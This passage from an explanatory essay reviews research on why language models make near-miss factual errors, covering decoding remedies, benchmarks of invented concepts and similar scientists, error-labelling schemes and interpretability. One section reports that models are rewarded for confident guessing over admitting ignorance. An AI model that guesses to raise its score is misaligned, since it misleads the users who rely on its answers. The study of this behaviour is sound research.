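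Relative length also gives a reason to expect more errors as more of the question fits the familiar version, as partial match predicts. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the setting of a thought experiment about a cat that may be alive or dead. GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. After a longer description of the box and its contents, it answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment. This is a single example, but it resembles the errors models make on altered riddles.

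OLMo is an open model with public training text, so Zhang and colleagues could compare its errors with actual frequencies in that text. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of the more common combination in the training text and none of the rarer one. If the count is right, the model may have learned no suitable names, and there would have been nothing to overshadow. But it also named Fei-Fei Li, who fits the question, so the count probably missed some mentions.

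### Giving the neglected word more weight

If a model neglects a word, hiding that word should hardly change its answer. Zhang and colleagues used this to design a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a program picks tokens and requires no further training. It hides words in the question one at a time and looks for one whose removal makes little difference. It then favours answers that become more probable when that word is present:

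score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the word hidden)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives "Presley" a probability of 0.90 and "Perkins" 0.08 when the prompt includes the statement that Elvis is the son of an actor. With "actor" hidden, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.02. "Presley" then scores ln(0.90/0.96), about −0.06, and "Perkins" scores ln(0.08/0.02), about 1.39, so the program picks "Perkins". To keep very improbable tokens from being picked, CoDA considers only tokens at least 1% as likely as the most likely one.

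The table shows how often two models gave exactly the right answer with the usual method, which picks the most probable token, and with CoDA.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, usual | Llama-2-7B, CoDA | Mistral-7B, usual | Mistral-7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a proverb with an unusual word | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Answer from a passage with a changed name | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
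| Give the date of a made-up event | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| Complete a sequence of random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |

The improvement on made-up events and random tokens suggests that the models had often learned the rarer fact but not used it. This is close to a known-but-unused error, although Zhang and colleagues did not use a separate question to confirm that the models knew the fact. Llama scored slightly lower on the dates when asked to reason step by step (40.4%, down from 41.4%).

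CoDA made much less difference on ordinary questions. Llama's score rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on school and university subjects. Either overshadowing causes few of the errors on such questions, or CoDA often fails to find the neglected word. Both would limit how much CoDA can reduce near-miss substitutions in everyday use.

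### Questions about things that do not exist

A model could also make both kinds of error in one answer by failing to notice that a name is unfamiliar and then describing something with a similar name. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) looked for this by asking about 62,411 concepts that do not exist. They built the names from parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

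Models often described these concepts as if they were real. Across six open models, this happened 33.4% of the time when they were asked what a concept was, but only 16.2% of the time when they were asked whether it existed. For invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 35.0% and 2.8%. The direct question works rather like a knowledge check, so the gap suggests that models could often have recognised the problem. But asking whether something exists also invites the answer "no", so part of the gap may reflect a greater willingness to give that answer. Some of the models that rejected the most invented concepts also rejected more real ones.

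Models were slightly more likely to accept an invented name when it was more similar to the real name it came from (a rank correlation of 0.21), as partial match predicts. The correlation was positive in all seven models that Jung and Gonen examined, but it is too weak to reliably predict whether a model will accept a particular name.

The search for silent substitutions used 2,260 of the concepts. Eight models answered four prompts about each, for a total of about 72,000 responses. In 3,656 of these, or 5%, the model treated the concept as real without repeating its exact name. Half of those responses contained a name with nearly the same spelling, and in 327 of them the new spelling did occur in the document collection.

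If all 327 counted as refusals to answer, the overall rate of false descriptions would fall by only 0.45 percentage points. But not all of them were about a different concept. Jung and Gonen inspected 97 and found that 54 were about the same concept with a slightly different spelling and 29 were about a different one. They could not decide about the other 14. If the same proportions hold for all 327, about 100 responses switched to a different concept with a similar name, or roughly one in 700.

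The true number of silent substitutions could be higher. Jung and Gonen did not count switches to concepts with very different names, because an automatic search for them returned many extraction errors and many responses that mentioned the change, such as "You might be referring to...". Their search would also miss responses that repeat the invented name and then describe something real.

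## Choosing between two similar scientists

When a model names the wrong director or birthplace, it is often unclear whether it had learned the right one. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) test this with a dataset called Scientist QA. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist and offers two similar names, and separate questions test recall of the fact that decides between them. Scientist QA is the larger part of the TrapQA collection, which also contains 500 questions about everyday decisions.

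The models choose between two names in this task, so it doesn't test whether they overlook a wrong name in a question or come up with one themselves. It is most similar to the question about Elvis Perkins, where GPT-4 chose "Presley" from a list.

### How the questions work

Hu and colleagues started with profiles from Wikipedia and Wikidata that list each scientist's occupations, awards, fields, notable works and education. They removed the names and used an OpenAI model to measure how similar the profiles were. For each very similar pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description meant to fit both scientists and added one fact that rules out exactly one of them. The researchers then used GPT to remove faulty questions.

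One question has two possible answers, Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. It describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who held the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and, in the last clue, never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein received it, so the answer is Witten.

Each question comes with two true-or-false knowledge checks, which the model answers separately. For this pair, the checks are whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. A model that gets both right has the facts it needs to choose Witten.

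On the website for the test, Hu and colleagues give four more examples. In one, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Einstein, and the deciding fact is that the person "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant both wrongly chose Einstein. In another, Einstein is the right answer and the chemist Ahmed Zewail the wrong one, because the person never won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Each of these questions includes a statement that the person described did not do or win something that the wrong candidate did.

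### Names alone and names with profiles

The models had no web access. In the main condition they saw only the two names and the question, and in the other they also saw both profiles. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong scientist and how it did on the knowledge checks, which apply to the main condition.

| Model | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Passed both checks | Errors after passing both | Share of all errors made after passing both |
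|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 0% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
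| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 3.38% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

Guessing would be wrong half the time, so DeepSeek V3.2 Chat did only moderately better than chance. When given the profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings. So they can follow a word like "never" when given the facts, but have difficulty recalling those facts or using them from memory.

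The condition with profiles can't reveal mistakes in the answer key, though. A profile that doesn't list an award is weak evidence that the scientist never won it. If the key and the prompt rely on the same incomplete profile, the answer of a model that reads the profile will match the key even where the key is wrong.

A Gemini model wrote the questions and may have picked facts that Gemini models tend to get right, which could also partly explain Gemini's low error rate. This makes comparisons between Gemini and the other models a little unfair, but it doesn't affect comparisons between two settings of the same model.

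To see whether the difficulty was limited to scientists, Hu and colleagues wrote 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 got 7.2% of the athlete questions wrong, 9.6% of the musician questions and 17.4% of the building questions, roughly the same range as for scientists.

### Did the models know the deciding fact?

In six of the eight settings, over half of the errors came after the model had passed both checks. This seems to confirm the prediction from the human experiments that many errors involve knowledge that is present but not used, but the share also depends heavily on how often a model passes both checks. Gemini passed both on 97% of questions, so most of its errors would come from those questions almost regardless of the cause.

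The error rate on questions where the model passed both checks is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of these questions, compared with 40% of the others. Knowing the facts helped, but apparently was often not enough.

Some of those passes may have been lucky, because each check has only two possible answers. Suppose a model has learned one of the two facts and answers the check on the other at random. It would pass both checks about as often as it passed only one, so the number of lucky passes would be about equal to the number of questions on which the model passed exactly one check.

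GPT-5.2 with high thinking passed exactly one check on 362 questions and chose the wrong scientist on 133 of them. If it also passed both checks by luck on another 362 and chose wrongly at the same rate, those questions would account for 133 of the 159 errors it made after passing both checks. This is close to a worst case, since a model that guesses the fact correctly is probably also more likely to choose the right scientist. For Claude with high thinking, the same calculation gives more errors than the model made, so the assumption must be too pessimistic for that model.

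Lucky passes would explain only 16 of Gemini's 57 such errors with low thinking and 18 of its 74 with high thinking. Gemini therefore provides the clearest evidence that models make errors about facts they know, even though it made the fewest errors.

### What more thinking changes

More thinking reduced Claude's error rate from 23.90% to 6.22%. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an error rate of 10.56%, compared with 37.23% for its chat model. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly. Gemini did slightly worse, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

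The improvement may occur because thinking helps a model recall facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. Across leading models, 10% to 20% of facts were accessible only with thinking. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) traces the benefit to two causes. The additional tokens let the model do more computation, regardless of their content, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

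Claude did pass both checks more often with high thinking, on 86.3% of questions instead of 76.3%. But this alone would have made little difference. If its error rates after passing and failing the checks had stayed as they were with low thinking, its overall error rate would have been

0.863 × 19.0% + 0.137 × 39.7% ≈ 21.8%

This accounts for only about 2 of the nearly 18 points by which Claude improved. The rest came from choosing the right scientist more often when its results on the checks were the same. Better recall could still be part of the reason, because a model may give a fact when asked directly but fail to retrieve it while reading a long description.

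Another explanation is that models find it hard to compare stored facts without writing them down. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2023) tested this with artificial data, so that it was clear what the models had learned. The models retrieved single facts very well but struggled with even simple comparisons unless they wrote out their reasoning both in training and when answering. The instructions for Scientist QA forbid reasoning in the reply, so a model with little or no thinking has hardly any opportunity to write out the comparison. On this view, the model may give the wrong name simply because it fails to compare the two facts, even if nothing about that name makes it a more likely answer.

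An independent experiment similarly found that models' choices can conflict with facts they can recall. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each. The models would have been right more often if they had compared their own figures. Thinking raised the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points, but they still sometimes contradicted their own figures. In many of the reasoning texts that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to settle on an answer before producing numbers to justify it.

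### The fame test

A simple explanation for the errors would be that models prefer the more famous scientist. To test it, Hu and colleagues gave each scientist a fame score based on three features of their Wikipedia page, each rescaled so that they could be averaged:

Fame = (page length + page views + number of external links) / 3

The wrong candidate was more famous in 1,793 of the 2,925 questions (61.30%). If fame had no effect on errors, a model should also choose the more famous scientist in about 61% of its errors. The results for GPT-5.2 with high thinking are as follows.

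| | Questions | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidate more famous | 1,793 | 8.20% | 147 |
| Wrong candidate not more famous | 1,132 | 13.52% | 153 |
| All questions | 2,925 | 10.26% | 300 |

Of the 300 errors, 147 (49%) favoured the more famous scientist, compared with about 184 expected from the base rate. Errors were less common in all eight settings when the wrong candidate was more famous. Claude with low thinking had an error rate of 17.40% in those cases and 34.19% otherwise. Errors were also less common when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%.

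Hu and colleagues conclude that these errors come from specific associations, such as the one between a scientist and an award, and not from the fame of a name. Their figures rule out fame as the main cause, but they don't show that it has no effect, because fame also influences which facts a model learns. To reject Einstein in the question about Witten, a model must have learned that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics, which a great many texts mention. To reject Zewail in favour of Einstein, it must have learned about Zewail's prize in chemistry, which is much less famous.

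The fact about the wrong candidate seems to matter more than the fact about the right one. When GPT-5.2 with high thinking passed only one of the two checks, it made errors on 46% of questions if it had missed the fact about the wrong candidate and 32% if it had missed the fact about the right one. The difference was in the same direction in all eight settings, although it was under two percentage points for Claude with high thinking. A famous wrong candidate could therefore pull a model toward the wrong answer and still produce fewer errors overall, because the fact that rules the candidate out is easier to recall.

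Hu and colleagues also looked at only the questions where the model passed exactly one check, and found that it chose the more famous scientist 45% to 50% of the time. The right answer is usually the less famous scientist, so a model that is indifferent to fame and right more often than not would choose the more famous one less than 50% of the time, the baseline they used. If the wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of these questions too, Claude with low thinking would have chosen the more famous scientist about 48% of the time if it were indifferent to fame. It did so 45% of the time, which suggests at most a slight preference for the less famous name.

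Other experiments controlled for fame more directly and found that it does matter. Abdallah and colleagues kept each question the same and changed only how well known the wrong options were, and accuracy changed a great deal. Lehmann and colleagues selected comparisons so that fame was independent of whether the model knew the right figures. Their models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger of two things was also the more famous. But fame is a sensible clue to a river's length, while it is little help in judging whether a scientist failed to win a particular prize. For Scientist QA, the most direct test would be to compare error rates by fame using only questions where the model passed both checks.

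### Two competing paths

Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model in which two chains of association compete. In the question about Fermi, the shortcut leads from "special relativity" to the person who formulated it, and so to Einstein. The correct path uses the whole statement, that the person did not formulate it, and leads to Fermi. Each path has a key, roughly the part of the prompt that the language model picks up on, and a task, roughly what it retrieves or does in response. Their main inequality is:

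P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ) / π(k*)] × [π(tₛ | kₛ) / π(t* | k*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≥ 1

Here z is the prompt, y is an answer, k is a key and t is a task. An s marks the shortcut and an asterisk marks the correct path. π gives the probability of a key or task from training alone, before the model sees the prompt, and ≳ means "approximately at least". The first ratio compares how common the two keys are, the second compares how common each task is given its key, and the third compares how reliably each path produces its answer. If the shortcut is at least as strong in all three respects, the wrong answer is at least as probable as the right one.

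As an invented example, suppose both paths start from equally common keys and are equally reliable, so the first and third ratios are 1. If naming who formulated a theory is 20 times as common a task as excluding that person, "Einstein" is about 20 times as probable as "Fermi". If those two answers were the only ones possible, the model would give "Einstein" a probability of about 95%.

This result depends on the strong assumption that the prompt itself favours neither path. The word "not" then has no influence on which path the model takes, although the question tests exactly that influence. Hu and colleagues relax the assumption in an extended version, where the prompt can make any path up to B times stronger or weaker. The shortcut then has to be more than B² times as common as the correct path to guarantee an error. A shortcut that is 20 times as common still guarantees one if B is 3,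 where the threshold is 9, but not if B is 5, where the threshold is 25.

The inequality gives the conditions under which an error must occur, but not how often they hold. The language models chose the right scientist on 63% to 97.5% of the questions, so the shortcut evidently doesn't mislead them most of the time. Predicting which questions a model will get wrong would require counting how often each association occurs in its training text, which Hu and colleagues had no access to.

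The result of the fame test is also hard to explain on this account. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often people and other entities appear in training text, and found a strong correlation with their popularity on Wikipedia. A famous scientist's achievements probably appear more often too, which should strengthen the shortcut to a famous wrong candidate. But models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was famous. The account could still be right if the correct path also becomes stronger in those cases, or if how often a specific pairing appears depends little on the person's fame. Testing these explanations would require counting the pairings in training text.

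All eight settings got the same ten questions wrong, which Hu and colleagues take as some support for shared shortcuts. If the settings had made their errors independently, there should have been no such questions. In one, where the deciding fact was about an award, every setting chose Leon Lederman over Steven Weinberg. In another, where it was about education, they all chose Rudolf Mössbauer over Klaus von Klitzing. In all ten, the wrong candidate has the attribute that the question rules out. But the same is true of the published examples that many models get right, so this can't explain why these ten are harder. The models may all lack the same obscure facts, or the answer key may be wrong.

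Replacing the sentence about the Nobel Prize with one saying that the person received the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize that Witten won but Einstein never did, would test the idea more directly. If a model that passes the checks for both prizes chooses Einstein only in the original version, the mention of the Nobel Prize probably misleads it.

The everyday questions in TrapQA apply the same idea to decisions. In one, a supervisor is waiting at an inspection pad to photograph the front bumper of a shuttle bus, and the model must say whether to drive the bus there or walk. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 got 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat got 36.4%. Like the altered riddles, these questions contain nearly everything the model needs, so missing knowledge probably doesn't cause the errors.

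### Detecting a wrong choice

Hu and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could detect the wrong choices. These methods score each answer by how suspicious it is. The usual measure of their success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

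Methods that used no outside evidence scored between 0.53 and 0.66. One of the weakest, at 0.528, was semantic entropy, a method from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It asks the model the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

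Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If a model answers "Einstein" five times and "Witten" five times, H is ln 2, or about 0.69, which signals uncertainty. If it answers "Einstein" all ten times, H is 0 and the method classifies the answer as safe, even though it is wrong.

On ordinary questions, semantic entropy had an average score of 0.790 across 30 combinations of older models and tasks. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and note that it doesn't suit errors a model makes consistently. Its low score on Scientist QA suggests that many errors there are consistent, as they would be if a strong association caused them. But a choice between two names also leaves less room for answers to vary than an open question does.

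A model's stated confidence is also an unreliable signal of whether its answer is right. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat gave an average confidence of 85 out of 100 for both its right and wrong answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro with low thinking averaged 97 for right answers and 76 for wrong ones.

By far the best method compared the answer with the profiles of both scientists, and scored 0.987. This is about as good as one would expect, since models given the profiles made almost no errors. But the method requires knowing who the other candidate is. Outside a test like this, a model answers an open question with one name, and the person or program checking the answer would first have to identify the scientist the model might have confused with the right one.

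## Asking again in other words to see whether the model knew

To write the knowledge checks for Scientist QA, Hu and colleagues had to know which fact the answer to each question depended on. A simpler test is to ask the original question again in different words. If the model then gets it right, it presumably had the fact all along. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort wrong answers this way and name one of the groups after the Moses illusion.

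*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) had already separated errors by models that lack the answer from errors by models that have it, and found that models often err despite having the knowledge. But researchers seldom check which kind of error they are studying. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination, the usual term for false statements by language models. About 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge to correct their errors, and most of those had not tested whether a different wording would have been enough.

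### The labelling rule

Kim and colleagues count only confident wrong answers as hallucinations, so "I don't know" is not one. They give the model the original question and then many variants of it, which differ in wording, in the instructions that come with the question, or in how randomly the program picks each token. They then label the question in four steps:

1. If the reply to the original question is right, there is no error.
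2. If that reply is not right but the reply to any variant is, the error is a semantic illusion.
3. If no reply is right and at least one expresses doubt, the label is expressed uncertainty.
4. If every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. Doctors use this word for false memories with which some patients fill gaps in their real ones.

The table applies the rule to the question of who directed *Casablanca*. All the replies are invented. The right answer is Michael Curtiz.

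| Original question | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallis | Hitchcock | Curtiz | Wallis | Semantic illusion |
| Wallis | Wallis | Wallis | Wallis | Confabulation |
| Wallis | Hitchcock | I don't know | Wallis | Expressed uncertainty |
| I don't know | Wallis | Curtiz | Wallis | Semantic illusion |
| Curtiz | Wallis | Wallis | Wallis | No error |

The last two rows show odd results. In the fourth, the model answered that it didn't know, yet the rule labels this a semantic illusion, which is supposed to be a kind of confident error. In the fifth, the model's only correct answer happened to be to the original question.

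"Semantic illusion" has a much wider meaning here than in research on people. It is clearer to call these errors recoverable and the confabulations persistent.

### Which errors the methods could correct

The questions came from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered them from memory. Kim and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI and combined them with three instructions and five settings for picking tokens, which makes 450 variants. They then added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The shares below are for ten variants of each question.

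| Instructions | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None invites doubt | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One invites doubt | 64% | 4% | 32% |

These figures do not show how common each kind of error is in ordinary use, because the researchers assembled the questions to cover all the categories.

The invitation turned most of the persistent errors into expressed uncertainty, so the models could often say they lacked an answer when given the option. But a single "I don't know" is enough for this label, and the model may still have answered the original question confidently. An error counts as recoverable if any reply is right, however many others admit doubt, so the additional instruction could raise the recoverable share but hardly lower it.

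Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven rely on signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers or patterns in the model's internal activity. When these seven flagged a recoverable error, they corrected it 29.5% of the time on average, compared with 3.9% for persistent errors. They failed to flag about a third of the errors in each group. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged.

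Part of the gap between 29.5% and 3.9% follows from the definitions. The model gets a recoverable question right in some of its replies, so anything that makes it answer again will sometimes correct the error. For the median recoverable question, 17% of Gemma's replies and 13% of Llama's were right. Asking again in other words would therefore have corrected a typical error about that often, so 29.5% is less impressive than it seems.

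Kim and colleagues point out that the methods used only the original questions, and that the gap also appears with methods that use no paraphrases. This shows that the methods did not exploit the labels, but the researchers still chose one group because its answers varied and the other because no variant produced the right answer.

### Knowledge or luck

A median of 17% is about five right replies out of 30, and 13% is about four. The test therefore treats a fact as accessible to the model even when the model usually gets it wrong, and a single lucky guess is enough. If each reply has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of at least one right reply in n attempts is

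1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The more times a model is asked a question, the more likely it is to guess the right answer by chance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. A model that picked one of 365 dates at random each time would have a 3% chance of being right at least once in 10 attempts, but a 71% chance in 450. One correct guess would make its error count as recoverable, even though it knew nothing about the date.

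Real models repeat their most likely guesses, so their attempts are not independent and the risk is usually lower. Kim and colleagues also recommend using only about ten variants and little or no randomness. Pure luck fits their results poorly. As they added paraphrases, the share of persistent errors that became recoverable levelled off at around a fifth to a quarter, whereas a long series of random guesses would keep producing new correct answers. Many trivia questions also have far too many possible answers for a blind guess to be right 17% of the time.

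The models probably had some relevant information, but it may have been incomplete. A model that has learned only that *Casablanca* is a 1940s Hollywood film could narrow the choice to a few directors and sometimes name Curtiz.

A paraphrase might also give away part of the answer. To test for this, Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer A after a variant V with its probability after the original question Q:

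ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

A helpful hint would make ΔI positive. The values centred near zero for both recoverable and persistent errors, so hints can't be the general explanation. A few paraphrases could still contain hints without shifting the average much, and one is enough to change an error's label.

The same result also counts against the idea that rewording lets the model reach knowledge it otherwise couldn't, since that should make the right answer more probable. It seems more likely that some wordings raise the right answer's probability slightly and others lower it, and that the right answer occasionally becomes more probable than the wrong one.

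A larger comparison of 13 models supports this. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, researchers from Google and the Technion asked about each of 2,150 facts in wording close to Wikipedia's and in more natural wording. They found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Individual answers may have changed, but neither phrasing was better overall.

Their standard for knowledge is also much stricter. They count a model as knowing a fact only if it answers each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions reverse the direction, for example by naming a club and asking which band played its first concert there. The fact behind a typical recoverable error in Kim and colleagues' study would not count as known by this standard.

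The researchers test separately whether a model has stored a fact, by showing it the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact and checking whether it can supply the rest. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% to 34%. This is better evidence that models often err about things they have learned than one right reply in 30 is, and it comes from much stronger models. But it covers only facts from Wikipedia, and models may more often lack facts that are less well documented.

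### What the borrowed name leaves out

Kim and colleagues chose the name "semantic illusion" because people who answer "two" to the Moses question know about Noah and can show it when asked differently. But the human illusion also depends on a close relation between the wrong name and the right one, which the labelling rule doesn't require. If the model in the first row of the invented table had named Taylor Swift instead of Wallis as the director, the label would be the same.

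Kim and colleagues suggest that associations in the prompt can make a wrong answer seem appropriate. They did not measure how the wrong answers were related to the right ones, so the 62% figure is not an estimate of how many errors were near-miss substitutions. Their questions also contained no errors, so the models gave wrong answers rather than overlooking a mistake in the question.

The rule can exclude even the original Moses error. Suppose a model answers "two" to every paraphrase of the Moses question. A paraphrase must keep the meaning, so every version still names Moses and "two" is always wrong. The rule would label this a confabulation, which Kim and colleagues associate with absent or inaccessible knowledge, even if the model answers "Noah" when asked who took the animals onto the ark.

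The same would happen with a model that chose Einstein over Witten in every wording, even though it knew which had won the Nobel Prize. The more strongly a related name attracts the model, the more likely the error is to persist, so the test may miss the strongest cases. Kim and colleagues accept that more variants could turn persistent errors into recoverable ones, and treat the persistent share as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. But more paraphrases would hardly help with errors like these. The researcher has to ask a different question, as in a knowledge check.

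The term "confabulation" can also cause confusion because other work, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), uses it for answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent from one attempt to the next. A model that names Wallis every time confabulates only in Kim and colleagues' sense. If it names Wallis, then Hitchcock, then Curtiz, it may be confabulating in the other sense, but Kim and colleagues would call its error a semantic illusion.

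### Guessing when the facts are missing

Kalai and colleagues explain many errors without assuming that the model failed to use something it knew. They consider the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and show that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is valid, because the model's probabilities can be used to make that judgement. Under certain conditions, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging. A model that has never seen someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it will write wrong dates.

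For arbitrary facts like these, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

s is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. If s is 20%, m is 364 and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least about 18% minus δ. Facts that appear once matter because their share is a good estimate of how much the data leave out altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

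This limit does not make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. The first stage of training tends to keep δ small, but later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues think this happens too rarely because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right then raises the expected score. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

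p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile when p is above 50% if the penalty is one point, or above 75% if it is three points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it usually declined to answer. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, but with a penalty of one point per error it would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8.

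They also tried a form of re-asking on four stronger models. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it kept the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the reported scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after comparing two | Wrong, after comparing two |
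|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The comparison removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and a third of those from Claude. It also removed some right answers from all four. The errors it removed could have been random guesses or lapses by a model that had the fact, since both can change from one attempt to the next. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model made twice.

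### Which errors each account covers

Kim and colleagues sort errors by whether the right answer ever appears, while Kalai and colleagues explain why models lack some answers and guess anyway. The table compares the two accounts on four errors.

| Error | Re-asking test | Missing facts and rewarded guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A different wrong birthday each time | Persistent, unless one guess is right | Explains the error |
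| Usually "Wallis", sometimes "Curtiz" | Recoverable | Explains why the model guesses, but not why it names Wallis |
| Always "Einstein", although the model knows the deciding facts | Persistent | Does not explain the error |
| Always "two" in reply to the Moses question, although the model knows about Noah | Persistent | Does not explain the error |

In the proof about birthdays, every date is equally likely to be the right one, so the theory predicts how often a model will be wrong but not which wrong answer it will give. Near-miss substitutions are different because the wrong answer is related to the right one in a particular way.

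Kalai and colleagues list causes other than missing facts, including false statements in the training data, unfamiliar kinds of question and models that are badly suited to a task. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes tokens instead of letters. The related model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its reasoning and correctly counted one. A model that always chooses Einstein despite knowing the deciding facts might also be badly suited to comparing them, but that would not explain why it chooses Einstein in particular.

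## What happens inside a model when it picks the wrong relative

A model's answers alone can't show why it names Wallis as the director of *Casablanca*, because different processes could lead to the same name. Researchers therefore also study the calculations a model performs before it answers, mostly in openly available models that are smaller or older than the leading ones.

### How researchers read and alter a model

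A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these numbers in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The numbers at the last token determine what the model writes next.

Researchers can use the numbers inside a model to check which word it would rank highest if it stopped at a given layer. They can also train a classifier on these numbers, as Wagner did to detect false premises, or break them down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable topic, such as Texas.

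A model may contain information that it doesn't use, so researchers also change the numbers inside it to see whether the answer changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When they suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it wrote "Sacramento" instead. The model had evidently used the state as an intermediate step.

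### First the kind of answer, then the answer

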